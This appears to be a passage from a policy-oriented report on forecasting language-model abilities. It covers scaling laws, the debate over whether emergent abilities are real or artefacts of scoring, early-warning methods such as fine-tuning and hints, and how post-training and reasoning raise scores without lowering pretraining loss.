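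A larger model can therefore have a lower loss on the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and still do worse on the question. Suppose a small model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.10 and no wrong answer more than 0.05. A larger model assigns the correct answer 0.30 and a plausible mistake 0.35. The loss on the correct answer has fallen from 2.30 to 1.20, but the larger model gets the question wrong because the mistake is more probable. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect choices do tend to rise together as compute grows, presumably because all the choices are sensible things to write and a better model assigns more probability to sensible text.

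They suggest fixing this by forecasting the probability of every wrong answer on every question. They don't know whether anyone can do this accurately, because the probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude. Bhagia and colleagues had tried a cruder version, a task loss that takes wrong answers into account, and it raised their relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to 18.3% for the smaller model.

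### Single tasks and averages

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with scale on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to interpret, or showed no trend.

The 39% figure depends on the models, tasks and methods used. The models were small, with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and many of the tasks may have been too hard for them. Lourie and colleagues also counted sudden jumps as failures because a straight line can't fit them, though a sigmoid sometimes can. They acknowledge that better methods might improve the figure.

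The trends also depended on details of the experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three of them behaved differently in the two sets of results. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell with scale in one group's models and followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups' setups differed slightly, for example in how many answers they offered. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages also reversed which of two training datasets seemed better for a reading test.

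Loss predicts test scores much better when the training data stays the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. A developer can therefore use loss to compare models within one series, but a regulator usually can't use it to compare models from two companies, because each company has its own data.

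The study that supplied the 46 tasks had reached a more cheerful conclusion by averaging. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models and related the average error rate on 17 tasks to the loss L:

Error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Gadre et al. (2024) predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average score on 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using about a twentieth of the compute needed to train it. They warned that scores on individual tasks can be hard to predict. They chose tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters already beat chance by 10 percentage points, so the average excluded abilities that appear only in larger models.

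In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI extrapolated test scores over a tenfold increase in compute. His predictions missed the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, by about 6 points, and missed scores on individual BIG-Bench tasks by an average of 18 points. Newer methods have smaller errors on the tests they cover, but scores on single tasks remain harder to predict. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) again found that test scores varied much more than loss, and that the loss on the answer text was usually smoother than accuracy.

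An average over many tests is easier to predict than a single test partly because unrelated errors tend to cancel. If a forecaster is off by 8 points on each of 16 tests, in unrelated directions, the forecast of the average will typically be off by only 2. Errors that shift every score the same way, such as those caused by an unexpectedly good training recipe, don't cancel.

Averaging also hides jumps. If each of 100 tests went from 0% to 100% at a different scale, the average would climb one point at a time and look smooth, although no ability arrived gradually. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence about any one ability, which is usually what concerns a regulator worried about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

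### How far each study looked ahead

A company that wants to predict the test scores of its largest model before training it has to extrapolate beyond the compute range of the models used in the fit. Interpolating within that range is easier, and the studies differ a good deal in which of the two they tested.

| Study | What it predicted | Distance from the fitted data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
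| Gadre and colleagues | Average of 17 tasks | About 20 times the compute | Within 1 point |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Eight single tests | About 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Twelve single tests | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points on average |
| Ruan and colleagues | Four single tasks | Stronger models than those in the fit | About 6 to 11 points |
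| Zhang and colleagues | Upper edge of scores on six benchmarks | Same range of compute, next period | Coverage within 2 points on four |
| Patel and colleagues | Ten single tests | 18 times further in one training run | 2.4 points on average |
| Hu and colleagues | 66 single tasks | From the first 20% of a run to the rest | 2.0 points on average |

The errors aren't directly comparable because the tests differ. Zhang and colleagues deliberately limited their main check to levels of compute that both periods shared, so it shows whether a boundary still holds a few months later but provides little evidence about models larger than any in the data. Patel and Hu predicted later results in training runs that had already started. A developer can use their method to estimate how a model will perform at the end of its run, but not how a larger model would perform.

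Only Bhagia and colleagues predicted scores on individual tests across a very large jump in compute. Their larger target model took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train. When they used the same ladder of small models to predict the scores of a model with 32 billion parameters, which took about three times as much compute, the errors grew.

### What a regulator could do with these forecasts

A regulator with access to a developer's small runs could get a useful forecast before training starts, at least for tests whose scores scale predictably. It should ask for a forecast for each test as well as for the average, along with the compute of the largest run in the fit and the noise between checkpoints. It could also ask for an update a fifth of the way through the run. Hu and colleagues' network was well calibrated at that point, as the ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time did so 77.6%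 of the time.

Without such access, the regulator could still track what open models achieve at each level of compute. This needn't take much testing, since Zhang and colleagues recovered almost the same boundaries with about 20% of the testing budget by choosing carefully which models to test. But the regulator would have to redo the work often, especially for mathematics, and it couldn't infer a particular model's abilities from its compute without knowing what data the developer used.

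A forecast error of a few points matters most near a threshold. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 50% on some test, and a developer forecasts 46%. If the typical error is 4 points, the model could easily score above or below 50%. The developer would have to prepare the safeguards anyway, or the regulator would have to set a lower trigger for preparation, perhaps 40%.

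When every small model scores at chance, there is no forecast to add a safety margin to. Proxy metrics are the most promising idea for such cases, since a model can follow an expert's solution before it can produce its own. But Patel and colleagues have so far used them to forecast accuracy only on fairly easy multiple-choice tests, not on agent tasks.

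## Whether abrupt abilities are real or produced by the way they are scored

Small models that all score at chance on a test may have been improving in ways the scoring didn't detect. If so, a finer measure would show the trend. Or models may really acquire the ability all at once, in which case rescoring old results won't reveal one. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

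### The abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They looked for scores that stay near random guessing over a range of model sizes and then rise well above it. Many of their cases use few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains a few solved problems and the model has to solve the next one without further training.

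The table lists some of their cases. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many times more training compute each model had than the next smaller model in its family.

| Ability | First model above chance | Training compute (FLOP) | Gap in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² | 2 times |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 14 times |
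| MMLU | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 43 times |
| MMLU | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 5.6 × 10²³ | 66 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 times |

With a 66-fold gap, nobody can tell whether Chinchilla's score would have jumped or climbed steadily.

The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers took the lack of improvement with size as a sign that scaling might not be enough, and suggested that the model's design might be to blame. They turned out to be wrong when Google's PaLM beat chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute.

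The scale at which an ability appears can also change. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, an earlier Google model, had scored near chance despite having more parameters and using more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may explain this.

Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and found no clear relationship between a task's subject and whether the ability to do it appeared suddenly. The share of sudden cases was fairly low in arithmetic and mathematics, although some of the earliest examples came from arithmetic.

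They also saw that scoring might be part of the explanation. On six of the tasks, LaMDA's loss on the correct answers improved with scale while its scores stayed near chance. But on three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, scores still jumped under measures that give partial credit. They concluded that strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

### How scoring can produce a jump

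In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring explains much more than that. Suppose that a model's loss on each token of an answer is L, so that it gets each token right with probability p = e^(−L), and that the answer has n tokens. If the errors are independent, then:

Chance of a perfect answer ≈ pⁿ = e^(−nL)

The loss can fall smoothly while the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero and then rises sharply. The formula assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and his co-authors admit that they aren't, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

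The same arithmetic applies to any task with many steps. Here is a task with 30 steps, where one failure ruins the whole:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 30 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 21% |
| 0.97 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 74% |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the error rate per step but adds only 4 points to the score for the whole task. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 53 points. A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. At 0.80 per step, a model would fail all the tasks in a test of 100 such tasks about 88% of the time.

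Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by asking four sizes of GPT-3 to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, the longer sums showed the familiar jump. When they instead counted how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each of the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. They also wrote many more test problems and found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. This is good evidence that the small models were making progress, but the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the trend could easily bend between those two sizes without the bend appearing in the data.

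"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately produced an apparent jump in ability by changing the scoring. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a cutoff, larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

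"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the abilities Wei had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics. Exact string match gives credit only for a perfect answer, and multiple choice grade gives credit only if the model puts the most probability on the correct option.

The 92% is the share of claimed jumps that were scored with those two metrics, not the share that vanished when someone rescored them. It would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use the two metrics, because if most results use them, most jumps will too, whatever the cause. The researchers did rescore some of LaMDA's multiple-choice results using the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

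Stanford HAI, an AI institute at the researchers' university, suggested that the paper might end the worry about unpredictable models. The paper itself is more careful, calling some of the claimed abilities mirages but saying it does not show that language models can't have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea.

### When the task really is all-or-nothing

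Partial credit helps a forecaster but not someone who needs the whole task to work. A break-in that fails at the last stage may get the attacker nothing, and cyber tests with many steps have the same structure. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that, in policy, the measure people care about may itself be discontinuous.

Even when the success rate per step follows a smooth trend, success on the whole task can therefore be hard to forecast. Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will succeed at each step 97% of the time, give or take 2 percentage points. That margin of error would match the better forecasts of single test scores, but the chance of completing all 30 steps could be anywhere from 21% to 74%. To forecast that chance to within about 5 points, the developer would need to know the success rate per step to within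 about 0.4 points.

The formula also assumes that the model gets one try at each step. If it can notice a failed step and repeat it once, the success rate per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and the chance of finishing the task rises from 4% to 74%. An attacker can also repeat the whole task. At 4% per attempt, 50 independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. A low score on a single attempt is poor evidence of safety when failures go unnoticed and do the attacker little harm.

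### Thresholds in the loss

The scoring explanation predicts that jumps will disappear when researchers use continuous measures. Several studies have found cases where they don't.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by pretraining loss instead of size. On eight of their twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise.

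The threshold was about the same for all four tests and for models of different sizes. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this series of models.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability also stayed flat and then rose. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this was not real progress. On a four-choice test, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, where lower is better, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the question, so only scores below 0.75 show that a model has learned something about the questions. They think the same problem affects the LaMDA results, where by their reading only the largest model did better than guessing.

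This is a strong reply on the Brier score, but the evidence for a threshold is incomplete. Du and colleagues used continuous measures only on the two multiple-choice exams, where a model also has to learn how to answer with a letter. The threshold on those exams might be the point where models learn the format, even if their knowledge was growing all along. The mathematics tests don't have this problem, but Du and colleagues scored them only by whether the final answer was right.

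The scores also rose gradually from guessing level after the threshold, so Du's result is better described as a corner in the curve than as a jump. A forecaster who had seen only the flat part still couldn't have known where the corner would be.

### Equally large models that learn or fail

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its training data.

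In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the models got larger, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, but the share of successful models rose more gradually. Models with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were.

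Random variation between training runs affects forecasts of the model size at which an ability will appear. Suppose 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of training runs produce an ability at four successively larger model sizes. A developer that trains one model at each size will probably see the ability appear suddenly, and a second developer using different random seeds may see it appear at a different size. If both trained hundreds of models at each size, they would see the share of models with the ability rise gradually.

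The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They also ran a version with real language models, in which they erased the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and retrained it 80 times on a mix of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, some models scored near 0% because they couldn't follow the answer format, while others scored 25% or more. A model three times larger scored at about chance or above with every seed.

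These 80 models formed two groups in their loss on the MMLU questions, but the distribution of their loss on the training text had a single smooth peak. A developer could therefore predict the training loss almost perfectly and still not know whether its model would learn the task. However, much of this experiment again concerns learning to answer multiple-choice questions, and retraining part of a small model is only a stand-in for training a large one many times.

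### What changes inside the model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, a June 2026 paper by Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, offers an explanation of what some models learn and others don't. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, using five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten seeds at each size.

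Language models of this type contain attention heads, which select the earlier tokens that matter for predicting the next one. An attention pattern is sparse if the head concentrates on only a few tokens. In the simplest task, the model received a sequence of numbers, then most of the same sequence again, and had to continue it. It could do this by finding the previous appearance of the latest number and copying the number that followed.

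The probability of the correct number stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing varied with the seed. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

Performance jumped when several attention heads learned where to attend. To test whether this caused the jump, the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the version of the model from just before it. This gave the earlier version most of the missing performance. It could already do much of the rest of the task and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

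A chart of probability can also hide early progress, since a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 looks flat but lowers the loss by 4.6 nats. The attention-head experiment is stronger evidence of a real change because it doesn't depend on the shape of the chart. In separate experiments on artificial tasks, Baherwani and colleagues found that longer inputs made the right pattern much harder to learn. Models given the longest inputs made no progress in 10,000 training steps, but learned the pattern immediately once the researchers nudged their attention towards the right places.

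All the Pythia models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary. Nobody has shown that an ability such as finding software flaws appears in the same way. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once, but again in small models.

### Fine-tuning small models as an early warning

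Even if an ability arrives suddenly, a developer may be able to see it coming. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning, which here means training a model further on examples of one task, makes the ability appear in weaker models. The more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They turned this into a forecast:

1. Take a series of models that all score near chance on the task when prompted.
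2. Fine-tune each one on different amounts of task data.
3. For each amount, find the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise.
4. Fit a curve to these points and extend it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The curve is E = k(log D)^α + C, where D is the number of examples, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and k, α and C are fitted constants.

They tried this on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models, forecasting from saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter version alone and checking the forecast against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tests, the forecast came within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the ability appeared. That margin is wide, since on OpenAI's scale, which uses different text, it would be more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

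By leaving out the stronger copies, they measured how far ahead the method worked:

| Test | Furthest successful forecast, in pretraining compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

If a developer quadruples its compute with each generation, the best of these results gives one generation of warning and the worst gives about half a generation. Snell and colleagues compare these results with OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores, which covered a 1,000-fold gap in compute but only on problems that small models could sometimes solve.

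They also made a forecast for APPS, a harder programming test on which Meta's Llama 2 models all scored below 0.2%. They predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger Llama 2 model to check this.

Fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as agent tasks. For a dangerous capability, the developer would also have to train models on examples of the dangerous task. If a fine-tuned small model succeeds, that is itself a warning, because anyone who can fine-tune that model could give it the same capability.

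In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (November 2026) used a newer method to forecast much further ahead. They made tests easier by giving models part of the solution. They showed its beginning, hid some of its words, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each token. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to β₁C + β₂H + β₃, where C is the logarithm of compute and H is the amount of help. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test.

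They used the stronger model and training runs of at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the GSM8K score of Marin's largest Delphi model, which took 10²³ FLOP to train. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%. The prediction from an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. The Delphi model already existed, so this was a test on known results.

The number of random seeds mattered here too. The average error over a series of such forecasts was 3.3 points with several seeds at most of the smaller sizes, but 10.2 points with only the original seed at each size. A safety team that wants an early warning may therefore need to repeat its small runs with different seeds. It also needs worked solutions to the test. Van Adrichem and colleagues have not yet tried the method on safety evaluations.

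### Which kinds of abruptness remain

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden under right-or-wrong scoring but gradual under a finer measure. The answer depends on how the score will be used. The finer measure is better for forecasting the ability, but judging whether a model can carry out an attack requires a score for the whole attack, which can rise abruptly even if every step improves smoothly.

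There is less evidence that a small increase in scale can take a model from no ability to mastery. Many of the published jumps occur between models of very different sizes, and when models are trained with many random seeds, the chance of success tends to rise gradually with scale. There is better evidence that some scores stay flat and then start to climb at a scale that can't be predicted from the earlier scores.

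Abilities can appear suddenly within a single training run, at least in small models. The later saved copies of Pythia are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so a jump between consecutive copies takes less than 1% of the run. A developer that tests throughout training can detect the jump soon after it happens but may get little warning beforehand. Testing only the finished model won't show when the ability appeared.

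Researchers have also foreseen some sudden abilities by fine-tuning models or giving them hints, but only on tests they already had, with example answers to train on or reveal.

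## How later training changes ability without changing pretraining loss

Researchers who study scaling laws mostly test models that have only been pretrained, which few people use. Before release, developers train their models with reinforcement learning, let them reason at length before answering, and connect them to tools such as web browsers. These steps can raise test scores a great deal without changing the pretraining loss, so a developer could forecast the loss perfectly and still badly misjudge what the released model can do.

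### Why the loss stays the same

Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, the model as it comes out of pretraining. In later reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Suppose a base model finds the right approach to a problem once in 50 attempts. Reinforcement learning can train it to use that approach, and so solve the problem, most of the time. Its pretraining loss is still the one measured on the base model.

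Measuring the loss again after reinforcement learning wouldn't help much to measure changes in ability, because the model would only have to guess the next token of a fixed text. It wouldn't have to plan, recover from its own mistakes or give up on a method that isn't working. A model could get much better at all of these while getting slightly worse at predicting other people's code.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often at great length, which lets them check a result and start again. They do this when someone uses them, but not when their loss is measured. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also acknowledges in his essay that such reasoning doesn't reduce a model's loss. Tools work outside the model. A model that makes mistakes multiplying long numbers stops making them once it can run a calculator, and a harness can also let it keep notes or test the code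 it writes.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, show how large the effect can be. François Chollet of the ARC Prize, which runs the test, said that scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%. The losses that OpenAI later published for GPT-4o and o3 differ by only about 0.002. The comparison is imperfect because o3 had trained on the test's public puzzles and OpenAI may have changed the model before releasing it.

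The 75.7% came from a run with a $10,000 limit on compute. With 172 times as much compute, o3 scored 87.5%, roughly halving its failure rate.

### Models with the same loss and different scores

Kaplan's December 2026 post compares pretraining loss with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the fullest account of the figures.

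| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the two companies' losses are on different scales, so the useful comparisons are within each company. OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss, and Anthropic's gained 10.5 points over three Claude models with no change in loss visible at three decimal places.

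A shared base model would explain the near-equal losses. OpenAI keeps secret how its models are related, but AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* offers as its best guess that most are modifications of one another, and that OpenAI made its reasoning models by training existing base models further. If o1 and o3 were both built on GPT-4o's base model, the comparison is close to an experiment in which only the later training changed.

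GPT-4.5, by contrast, had a lower loss than o3 but no comparable training in reasoning, and it scored 12 points lower. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) also reports this objection from Kaplan.

Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how far loss would have had to fall to produce the same gain through pretraining alone. Neither is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed a loss of about 0.84 to match o3's score. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, so reaching 0.84 would have taken nearly three years. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on only two models, which surely differed in other ways too.

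The index may also overstate how capable reasoning models are, because reinforcement learning is easiest to use on problems whose answers a program can check, and benchmarks contain many of these. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models as released to the public, so comparisons between the two companies call for caution. This is less of a concern when comparing o3 with GPT-4.5, which are both OpenAI models.

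thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. This may understate the contribution of pretraining. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary of tokens with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for that. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so uncorrected figures would make the improvement look smaller than it was. This problem should not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, because all three came after the switch.

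Policymakers were slow to account for the change. In January 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that laws in several countries were based on the assumption that better AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning.

Pretraining loss and ability have moved together more closely in 2026, at least at Anthropic. Between Fable 5 and an unreleased November model, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the AECI score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. But an unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) and still had a slightly lower AECI score (175.8 against 177.4). At OpenAI, loss has fallen several times faster since early 2026, but 机器之心 reports that METR, the research group where Cotra and Denain work, found no matching acceleration in the ECI.

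Kaplan concludes that pretraining loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A developer whose new base model has a very low loss should expect a strong product. If the loss is no lower than last year's, the developer still has to test the finished model, because pretraining loss would not have distinguished o3 from GPT-4o.

### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

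In November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to turn such comparisons into a rate. He used open-weight models, which anyone can download, because outsiders can measure the loss of their base models. His sample was 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He fitted a straight-line formula:

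ECI = a + b·L + c·t

L is the base model's loss, adjusted for differences in tokens, and t is the finished model's release date. The coefficient c is the yearly gain in score at a fixed loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year over the same era, so improvement at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

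The formula fitted well, with an R² of 0.90. Ivanov also measured the loss on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous), all written after the models' training data ended, and the choice of mixture made little difference. This partly addresses the complaint that OpenAI's figures use only code. Recent models train more on code, so their losses on it might fall faster than their general ability rises.

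The estimate rests on only nineteen models, though, and Ivanov had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too big for his machine. The release date is also a proxy for everything besides loss that changed over time, including longer reasoning and any tuning for popular benchmarks. Some developers of open models train on answers written by stronger closed models, so part of the gain at a fixed loss may come from the closed models' better pretraining.

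The 52% also comes from dividing the average trend across all 19 models by the trend for the best ones, and these trends measure different things. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit on loss pushed companies to put all their effort into later training.

The Claude figures suggest that the rate can be higher for a while. The gain of 10.5 points in the eight months between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet works out to about 16 points a year, though a point on the AECI may not equal a point on the ECI. Ivanov's estimate leaves out the one-off gain from learning to reason, because every model in his sample was already a reasoning model.

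### Post-training gains as equivalent compute

Before reasoning models existed, researchers knew they could improve a finished model cheaply. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed methods such as tool use, better prompting and picking the best of several answers. They compared these methods by compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a test score and a new tool adds 7. The tool then gives the same improvement as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or about 5.

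"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews methods applied after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. Most of these methods improved benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

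These figures came from published results, not new experiments, and each applies to one kind of task. For example, a web browser helps a model answer questions about recent events but does little for its proofs. A forecaster also can't multiply the gains from several methods, because two methods may fix the same mistakes. The conversion also needs a reliable curve relating compute to the test score, and many tests have none.

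### Whether reinforcement learning has its own scaling laws

If gains from reinforcement learning followed their own curve, a forecaster could use it alongside the pretraining curve. Kaplan thinks these gains increase predictably with compute, according to *Scaling Laws and the Road to Human-Level AI*, an unsigned summary of one of his talks.

Better evidence comes from Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, who in 2025 spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on experiments with reinforcement learning. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

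R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the highest share this recipe can reach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run accurately predicted the next 50,000.

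They also found that some choices in the training recipe changed the limit of the model's performance, while others mostly changed how quickly the model approached it. A method that looked better early in training could end up worse, which is a problem for a developer that wants to choose its method from small runs.

A forecaster needs to see a substantial part of the curve before estimating its ceiling. In an invented example, two runs both start at 20% and have a B of 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and is halfway from its start to that ceiling at 10,000 GPU-hours. The other has a ceiling of 100% and reaches its halfway point at 20,000 GPU-hours.

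| GPU-hours | Score with a ceiling of 60% | Score with a ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21.9% | 22.0% |
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 86.7% |

After 1,000 GPU-hours, nobody could tell the two runs apart through ordinary noise, but their final scores differ by 30 points.

Khatri's forecast covered only a doubling of compute, a far smaller increase than forecasts of pretraining loss have covered. It also concerned mathematics problems like those in training. A developer that trains a model on mathematics and code can follow its progress on both and still not know what the model has learned about other tasks, such as breaking into networks.

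Outsiders also don't know when a company will start using these methods on a large scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this was a speed-up at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one only in late 2025. He suspects that both came from scaling up reinforcement learning for reasoning. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

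### Whether later training needs better pretraining

Pachocki agrees that pretraining loss doesn't capture later advances, but he gives them a smaller role because he thinks the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. A good reason to think so is that reinforcement learning can only reward successes that the model actually produces. A base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 63% chance of producing at least one success to learn from in 100 attempts, but one that solves it once in a million will almost certainly produce none.

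*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* cites evidence from open models that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining compute. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that the company's founders originally scaled models up because small ones weren't smart enough to learn from human feedback. Khatri's results fit this too, since a larger model had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter one and surpassed its performance with about a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

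Companies can still choose to focus on later training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less total compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably not repeat this drop in compute.

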